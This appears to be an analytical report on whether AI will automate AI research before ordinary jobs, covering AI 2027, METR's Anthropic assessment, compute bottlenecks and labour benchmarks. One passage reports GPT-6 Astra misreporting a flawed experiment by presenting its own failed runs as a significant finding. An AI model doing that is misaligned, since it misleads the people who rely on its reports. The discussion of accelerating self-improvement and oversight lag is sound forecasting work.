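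Lasting unemployment may require even more than Karnofsky supposes. If compute is limited, firms will use AI where it earns the most, and may still hire people for other work that AI could do better. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* argues that people remain employable as long as their work is worth more than the cost of integrating them, including training and communication. Nobody employs chimpanzees, because integrating them would cost more than their work is worth. A human driver could remain employable long after AI had become the better driver, though perhaps at a very low wage.

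Karnofsky is less convincing when he treats temporary displacement as not importantly different from the usual creation and destruction of jobs. If AI took over trucking, call centres and bookkeeping within the same three years, millions of people would compete for the same openings, and many would spend a long time out of work even if they all eventually found jobs.

His argument is compatible with much of Erdil and Barnett's, because they forecast displacement while he is writing about durable unemployment. But his argument shows that mass unemployment would be a poor warning signal. A government that waited for it before preparing for superintelligence might still be waiting when AI could do most scientific work.

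### Why AI research might come early

Karnofsky thinks AI could automate science without matching people at certain physical skills, while the list of a medical scientist's tasks suggests that it couldn't. Both can be right, because some sciences require more physical work than others. A medical scientist has to handle tissue, whereas an AI researcher writes code, starts experiments in a distant data centre and reads the results on a screen. Technicians have to replace broken machines in the data centre, and factories have to make the chips, but the research itself involves almost no physical work.

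O*NET describes AI research too broadly to show how much of it AI can do. Denain, Kwon and Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) therefore proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories. One group of tasks, for example, involves monitoring training runs and fixing problems as they emerge. The paper rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, but repeating them over time could show which parts of the job AI has taken over and which it still barely helps with.

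Other features of AI research make it attractive to automate early:

- **Pay.** The first AI systems that can work independently for days may be expensive to run. Companies would then use them first where human labour is also expensive, and leading AI researchers earn very high salaries.
- **Tolerance of failure.** A researcher who has 99 bad ideas and one excellent one can have a superb year. A surgeon can't work that way. AI with flashes of brilliance could therefore be useful in research well before it was reliable enough for an operating theatre.
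- **Regulation.** Few rules require a licensed human to carry out an AI experiment, whereas many professions reserve particular tasks for people.
- **Familiarity.** AI companies know more about AI research than about accountancy or nursing. They can also train their models on years of their own code and experiments.

Patel adds that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already excels at, because both reward enormous persistence in trying things that nobody has got round to. The comparison works best for research problems whose answers are easy to check. Software can check every step of a formal proof, but finding out whether a new training method still works on a very large model may take weeks and a great deal of compute, so a researcher needs good judgement about which methods to try.

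Erdil and Barnett still have a serious argument even if they accept most of this. Even without laboratory work, AI research requires using complicated software, coordinating with colleagues and keeping a project going for months, as well as abstract reasoning. An AI that could do all that could probably handle insurance claims or plan a company's deliveries, so it might become possible to automate ordinary office work at about the same time or earlier.

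Firms don't automate work as soon as it becomes possible. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes able to do ordinary office work two years before it can do AI research. A typical firm needs five years to buy the system, test it and reorganise around it. The company that developed the AI needs only three months to automate its own research, because its staff built the system and already use earlier versions every day. AI research would then be automated almost three years before office work at a typical firm.

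| Kind of work | AI becomes able to do it | Time to adopt | AI does most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Start of year 1 | 5 years | Start of year 6 |
| AI research | Start of year 3 | 3 months | Spring of year 3 |

In this example, AI research is automated nearly three years before office work, even though office work was technically easier to automate. Firms would by then have spent more than two years adopting AI, so offices would already have changed a good deal. The public would know about job losses and unreliable agents, but most of the reorganisation, and much of what people could learn from it, would still be to come.

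### A forecast that puts coding first

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) works through this order month by month. In its scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains its models to be especially good at AI research because faster research would keep it ahead of its American competitors and of China.

AI does have some effect on ordinary jobs early on. By late 2026, it has taken some jobs and created others, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. In March 2027, OpenBrain develops a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and cheaply. OpenBrain does not release the system. By June, most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful.

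OpenBrain doesn't sell a cheaper version to the public until July. This version is better than a typical OpenBrain employee, and companies almost stop hiring new programmers. By August, OpenBrain has AI that can do all the thinking involved in AI research better than the best humans, and in December it has superintelligence.

Superintelligence therefore arrives about five months after the public gets a cheap, capable remote worker, and roughly a year after the trouble in the software job market begins. A law that took two years to pass and enforce would come too late even if parliament started work on it when the first junior programmers lost their jobs.

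By keeping its best models secret, OpenBrain gives officials some more time before any wider job losses. But courts, insurers and voters get no experience of those models in the meantime, so the delay does little to prepare them.

Kokotajlo told Douthat that AI companies were concentrating on coding, so programmers would be among the first to lose their jobs, though call-centre workers might lose theirs sooner. He agreed that most jobs would be safe for about 18 months. After that, automated coding would speed up AI research, and many other jobs would be automated soon afterwards. Robots would replace plumbers and electricians later, once superintelligent systems had designed the robots and worked out how to train them.

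Douthat guessed that robot plumbers would take another five to ten years even then, because someone has to find land, get permits and organise suppliers. Kokotajlo expected them substantially sooner, since governments afraid of falling behind China would remove the rules. On either view, AI research would be automated before plumbing.

The dates were less certain than the title implies. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, and by the time of the interview Kokotajlo was guessing 2028. Moving the whole sequence back a year would give governments more time before it began, but the gap between the cheap remote worker and superintelligence would be just as short.

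### Economic value and strategic importance

Erdil and Barnett's figures help predict where AI will earn most of its money, but they are a poor guide to which uses will be most dangerous or which ones governments will want first. Chip designers, code-breakers, weapons engineers and AI researchers receive a tiny share of any country's wages. Yet a government that automated their work before its rivals did would gain far more power than one that automated shops and hair salons, even if automating them added more to national income.

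Firms generally capture little of the value of their research, but this is less true of AI companies, which gives them more incentive to automate it. A drug company's discovery may benefit competitors who learn from it, whereas an AI company can keep a better training method secret and use it to build the next model it sells. A developer also employs only thousands of researchers, so replacing them would take a modest part of its compute. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of its coding system on 6% of its compute.

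Ordinary work could bring in most of AI's revenue even if AI research were the first demanding profession to be largely automated. Data centres are extremely expensive, and companies that sell AI agents to banks and retailers can afford more of them. This gives developers a strong reason to automate ordinary jobs while they automate their own research, so the two may well overlap.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automated AI research would lead to a sudden leap, because experiments need compute as well as ideas. If they are right about that, AI research could be automated early and still leave years for ordinary work to change.

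### Evidence from 2026

AI companies have made their own research an early target for automation, as *AI 2027* predicted, but people still direct it and do much of the work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Use of coding agents was growing faster among OpenAI's researchers than among its other teams. This comparison covers only one company, whose other teams also have easy access to the best AI, but it is some evidence that research won't be automated late.

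A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November and looked at where the agents' performance was uneven. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegated.

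The agents were much better at some parts of the job than others. Without help, they completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of those to launch runs and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. People still supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with all the central ideas they identified in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

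These results give Erdil and Barnett some support. Real research demands much more than solving well-defined problems, and people still have to do much of the work even when agents can prove theorems. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) similarly argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they favour tasks that software can easily mark as right or wrong. In Naam's analysis, the length of task that agents could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* had projected.

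The evidence suggests that AI research will take longer to automate than benchmarks imply, which leaves more time for ordinary jobs to be automated first, but it doesn't show that they will be. Messiness also holds back automation in offices, often more than in AI research, because an office may have no quick way to tell whether an agent has done a good job.

The pace of *AI 2027* has been harder to judge than its order. Early in the year, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had revised the group's outlook, concluding that AI was speeding up AI progress about five months ahead of the scenario. That conclusion rested mainly on new estimates from METR, an organisation that measures what AI can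 do.

They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the update, agrees about the order but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

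Erdil and Barnett's main prediction, that disruptive waves of automation will precede explosive progress, could still prove correct, since explosive progress across the economy has not happened. Their general claim that AI would master routine work before research looks weaker. It remains plausible for medicine, chemistry and other laboratory sciences, but AI research and mathematics have turned out to be early targets for automation.

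AI might also automate its own research first and ordinary work second, and become superintelligent only after both, though neither side emphasises this order. Most forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon assume that an AI which is superhuman at AI research will soon lead to one that is superhuman at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that many people who expect superintelligence later dispute this assumption, and that faster research inside an AI company is no evidence for it. AI may also need data from other fields to become superhuman in them. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but isn't sure of it.

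If ordinary jobs depend on knowledge that can only be gained in the workplace, an AI company could have fully automated research and still not know enough about how a good nurse calms a frightened patient or how a site manager handles a late delivery. It would have to get its systems into hospitals and onto building sites to learn this, which would take time however quickly its own researchers worked.

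## How short could AI-driven research make the stage?

A company that automates its own research can keep improving its AI while other firms are still deciding whether to buy it. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, the automation stage could end while most offices are only partly reorganised. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that already delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. It adds that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that AI gaining this ability isn't inevitable but could happen before most institutions are ready.

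### The feedback loop

AI research becomes a loop in four steps:

1. A company trains a better model.
2. Copies of the model write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, which adds to the labour of the human researchers.
3. This labour and the company's compute together produce better ways to train AI.
4. The company uses them to train a still better model, which can do more of the research.

AI researchers already use AI every day, so some version of this loop is already running. The length of the stage depends on whether the loop speeds up. Better AI adds research effort, but each further improvement takes more work because researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. Suppose the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last. If better AI has tripled research effort, the improvement takes two thirds as long as the last one did. If AI has raised effort by only 50%, the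 improvement takes a third longer and the loop slows down.

The earlier example of usable time had a six-year stage and governments that needed two years to respond. Divide the progress in that stage into six equal steps, each of which would take a year at the original speed:

| What happens to the speed | Length of stage | Time for the last three steps | Usable time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step takes a year | 6 years | 3 years | 4 years |
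| The first step takes a year, the others six months each | 3.5 years | 18 months | 1.5 years |
| Each step takes half as long as the one before | About 2 years | Under 3 months | None |

A one-time speed-up shortens the stage but still gives people a year and a half with the more advanced half of its systems, whereas they have less than three months if the speed-up continues. In that case, courts, insurers and safety researchers would have the least experience with the systems that most resemble superintelligence.

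### Why compute might stop an explosion

Testing an idea for a new training method takes compute. If a company had a million brilliant AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers would be waiting to run their tests. How much this would slow research depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input, such as labour, can replace another, such as compute. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

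Economists have two standard formulas for combining inputs. In both of them here, L is research labour, C is compute, and R is research input, the combined effort that produces discoveries. All three start at 1, and labour and compute have equal weights. The Cobb-Douglas formula is:

R = L^0.5 × C^0.5

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula is more general:

R = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

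Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. Cobb-Douglas is the special case in which σ is 1.

Suppose AI multiplies labour by ten while compute stays the same. Under Cobb-Douglas, research input rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, it rises by a factor of about 2.4. In that case ρ is about −0.43, so 10^ρ is about 0.37, the average of that and 1 is about 0.69, and 0.69^(1/ρ) is about 2.4.

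The two results are fairly close, but they diverge as labour (L) grows. With an elasticity of 0.7, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L rises, so research input approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), or about 5.

| Research labour | Research input under Cobb-Douglas | Research input with an elasticity of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.7 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.5 times |
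| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 times |

This is why Erdil and Barnett doubt that automated research would cause a sudden leap. With an elasticity of 0.7, the first tenfold increase in labour raises research input by 140%, while going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold adds only about 20%. Meanwhile, discoveries keep getting harder. If the next improvement takes three times as much work, progress with ten times the labour is slightly faster than before under Cobb-Douglas, but slower with an elasticity of 0.7. The feedback loop then fades, and further progress depends on how fast the company can add compute by building data centres and buying chips.

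Even then, the stage could be short. At five times the original speed, ten years of research would take two if discoveries didn't get harder. The limit also rises with compute, so a company that doubled its compute could reach ten times its original research input. More efficient training methods raise the limit too, because the same chips can run more experiments. Governments could therefore have far less time than they expected, even if Erdil and Barnett are right that compute would prevent an explosion.

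The limit is also extremely sensitive to the elasticity. With equal weights, unlimited labour would only double research input at an elasticity of 0.5, but would multiply it by 16 at 0.8 and by 512 at 0.9. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity by fitting two versions of the CES formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. AI did little of the research in those years, and an estimate from human teams may not hold for a company whose research labour grows tenfold in a year while its compute grows at the usual rate. The formulas therefore show that the disagreement about compute is over the elasticity, but they can't settle it.

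### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on how fast the loop is running is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

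METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

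The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason, according to Bot Mutiny, is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic trains its models less closely to the benchmarks than other companies do.

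Progress on benchmarks can also speed up without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. Because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, the objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* applies here too. If progress on well-specified tasks became twice as fast, progress on the messy work that fills most jobs might speed up by less.

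METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, the pace rose by 0.9 times its old level, with AI contributing about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

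Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their average estimate in informal Slack polls was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

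In one researcher's account of the productivity gains, people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they now try far more of them. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still fail, and it may have to wait for a training run, so limited compute can also restrict what one person gets done in a week.

People still direct the work. METR found that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Earlier in the year, METR tested independent research by having six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved many times. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best, GPT-5.5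 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, and Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" in more independent work.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

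METR also disclosed pressures on its own judgement. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. That check would have been especially useful for judging whether the company was using its faster research to prepare for stronger systems.

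METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. A 12-month outlook is also too short to rule out the limit in the CES formula, because that limit becomes severe only once AI supplies far more labour.

METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. If progress everywhere doubled in speed and stayed there, the earlier example would leave one year of usable time. METR's range runs from 1.3 times, which would leave about 2.6 years, to 3 times, which would leave none. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show whether a law that takes two years would arrive in time, even without further acceleration.

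### How late the public finds out

The assessment also revealed a delay that uses up some of this time. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a less certain estimate, centered just below 2, and that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

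METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review nearly four months after that date. If there were only one year of usable time, a delay that long would use up almost a third of it.

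People who watch only released models will also tend to notice an acceleration late. Anthropic finished training three of the models in METR's data between July and October without releasing them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi observes that from the public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and its underlying rate had not changed. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to maintain. Even specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

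### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be adding much more than double the research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps.

AI improves partly because companies train it with more compute and partly because better algorithms get more out of each unit of compute. The growth of training compute did not speed up, so algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubled to four units and compute still contributed one, algorithms would have to contribute three, making algorithmic progress three times as fast. If compute used to contribute only a third of the total, algorithmic progress would have to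 be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra proposes 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody is sure how large the speed-up is or how much of it comes from AI.

Discovering better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula that weights compute and labour roughly equally, so tripling research input with the same compute takes nine times the labour. The range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9 times the labour.

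Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that after several months of this, AI multiplies research labour by about ten, as if every researcher at Anthropic could do ten days' work in one.

The result is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported, but the agreement is weak evidence because METR gives the polls very little weight and Cotra's own number could easily be much higher or lower. Other evidence gives only a lower bound. Anthropic says contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa argues from this figure in one of METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

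The squaring step makes the estimate very sensitive to METR's central figure. If compute and algorithms contributed equally in the past, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times would require about 2.6 times the labour, and a speed-up of 3 times would require 25 times the labour. Both speed-ups are within the range that METR would not have found surprising. These figures leave out the extra labour needed for harder discoveries.

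The choice of formula matters even more for forecasts, so two people who agree completely about the past year could make very different predictions for the next one. With an elasticity of 0.7, tripling research input would take about 26 times the labour, instead of nine times under Cobb-Douglas, which means AI would already have contributed much more than Cotra supposes. But it would have much less left to contribute, because research input could reach only about five times its starting level until the company got more compute. From three times that level, even unlimited labour could speed up research by only another two thirds, whereas Cobb-Douglas sets no such limit.

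Cotra thinks a reasonable default is for AI to speed up researchers more and more as it improves. If the acceleration compounds, an extrapolation that Cotra calls naive gives superintelligence within a year. That would leave no time for any response that took longer than a year. The extrapolation requires the compounding to continue through every bottleneck that Anthropic's researchers might meet. But a doubled rate of progress was already faster than most outside researchers had projected, so forecasters can't dismiss the possibility just because a year sounds absurdly short.

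### Shorter timelines and an explosion

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who writes for Forethought, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and moderate evidence that, once it has, progress will keep accelerating until AI is superintelligent.

If METR is right, AI already speeds up research more than Davidson expected and is also improving faster than he expected, so full automation will come sooner than he thought.

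To judge whether an explosion would follow, Davidson divides the loop into three links and considers what METR's findings show about each:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** AI's benchmark scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress, yet the amount of useful research labour grew a great deal. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before.
- **From more labour to more research effort.** Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, so the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute speeds up too, looks wrong. But a doubling can't test the more moderate view that compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson finds that view more plausible, and he changed his mind only slightly about this link.
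- **From more research effort to better AI.** Some of the recent speed-up may have come from discoveries being easier to make than expected. That would make this link a bit stronger than he had thought.

Doubting that AI caused the acceleration doesn't fully answer the argument. If AI added little labour and progress still doubled, then either other inputs such as hiring and experiment compute grew faster, or research has become more productive than anyone thought. More productive research would strengthen the loop.

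Some new algorithms may work only in very large training runs, which could slow progress because researchers couldn't discover or benefit from them until they had more compute. Small experiments would then be a poor substitute for large ones, however many AI researchers ran them. Davidson thinks METR's failure to find bottlenecks is only slight evidence against this possibility, because METR wasn't confident and Anthropic had removed the details.

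He concludes that the evidence makes accelerating progress more likely but "could still go either way". His distinction matters less for the length of the stage than it might seem, because he expects automated research to make AI progress much faster even without continuing acceleration. That case is the second row of the table of six steps, where a single speed-up cuts the stage from 6 years to 3.5. An explosion would add the problem in the last row, where the most advanced systems follow one another within weeks. METR's findings are quite strong evidence for a shorter stage, but weaker evidence that it would end this way.

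Economists working with METR had reached a similar position before the Anthropic data were available. In a July note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they wrote with seven other economists. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate by itself or to run without humans. They prefer to measure how strong the feedback is by breaking it into separate effects, much as Davidson does. Of these effects, they are least sure about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable.

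In Whitfill and Cunningham's models, the acceleration can fade because data, experiments or compute run short, because AI becomes excellent at research but not equally good at other work, or because a gain in one kind of algorithm doesn't carry over to others. They found none of the evidence for these limits overwhelming, and they could not rule out a rapid, lasting acceleration. Their numerical estimates are a loose first draft, so the models don't forecast the stage's length. But they do show that planning only for a long stage relies on a bottleneck that nobody has yet demonstrated.

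### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A second company, OpenAI, has published evidence from *pretraining*, the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the *loss* of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

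*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the record, fits two straight lines to it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as companies use more compute and data, would suggest a slowdown.

The acceleration does not show that AI research as a whole became seven times faster, or that AI caused the change. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration came from fixing a problem with scaling up pretraining, which OpenAI had struggled with for two years. On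 this account, solving the problem around March 2026 let OpenAI apply two years of accumulated human research at once, and then quickly use compute that it had not been able to use well before.

If gw is right, much of the acceleration was catching up, and the steep line should flatten once OpenAI has cleared the backlog. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but this explanation fits OpenAI's account better than runaway self-improvement does. The steep line also covers less than a year. The data are therefore weaker evidence for a self-sustaining loop than METR's assessment of Anthropic, even though their figure of seven is much larger than METR's figure of two.

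Loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and it also falls over time. He points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later part of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Progress there could shorten the transitional stage without lowering the loss. The loss also can't fall to zero, because no model can predict every piece of text with certainty. OpenAI expects smaller drops to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the unknown minimum. If so, a flatter curve would be poor evidence that AI progress had slowed.

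Pachocki thinks the larger acceleration may still be ahead. He saw AI solve one open mathematical problem after another once it reached a certain level, and argues that something similar could happen in pretraining research, perhaps as early as 2027. He accepts that pretraining research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, so a shortage of compute would matter more there. But he notes that researchers have often missed simple insights for years. An AI that found several such insights would need relatively few experiments to confirm them, so the limit in the CES formula might not stop the acceleration early. He also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, though probably not fast enough for companies to make full use of the acceleration safely.

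OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear when loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. At the rate since February 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months. At the earlier rate, it would take roughly three years, so a law that takes two years to pass and enforce could be in effect before those abilities appear.

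## What has happened to jobs as AI has become more capable?

Between late 2025 and late 2026, AI became much better at paid work, while unemployment in the United States fell. Some people have lost work to AI, but too few to stand out in the national figures.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete the kind of work that people pay freelancers to do. Its 240 projects, mostly collected from professionals on the online marketplace Upwork, include animations, floor plans, product designs and data analyses. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

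An AI agent receives the brief and files for each project, and trained judges compare its work with the professional's. The work passes if the judges think it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score is the percentage of projects that pass. The judges agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, in results released with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That was about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

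Better tools probably explain some of the rise. In the July test, agents had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. But firms can buy these tools too, so the higher scores are still some evidence of which jobs AI could do.

Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Freelancers also have to find clients, work out what they want and reassure them when they dislike the first draft.

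Some of the failures are also easy to miss. When a project called for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 made an attractive one with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was crude and had no textures. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed about 6%. A company that relied on AI to check AI's work could therefore think its agents succeeded almost three times as often as they did.

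### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs. The first round gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still didn't meet the full standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

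A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI saves 65% of the work, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Somebody who knew the subject would have to notice the mistake, work out its cause and run the experiment again.

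This test covers one small research organisation, whose staff wrote the tasks and set the standard, so it can't show how well AI would do in a hospital or a tax office. But it includes much of what benchmarks leave out, such as gathering background information and deciding what matters.

AI did far better on some extremely hard problems during the same month. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. An AI system can thus help solve a major mathematical problem even though related systems fail to plan an ordinary experiment.

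One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which it defines as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It adds that this definition excludes most jobs, since using a computer is only one of their many tasks.

### The American job market

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best Remote Labor Index score, October 2025 and November 2026 | 2.5% | 41.3% |
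| US unemployment rate, November | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Average number of jobs added per month | 9,700 | 70,000 |

Unemployment fell to 4% in November, but employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year, the smallest increase in almost six years. Hotels, restaurants and bars made the largest cuts, followed by transport and warehousing firms. Most of that work is physical, so AI agents that work on a computer are unlikely to explain the losses.

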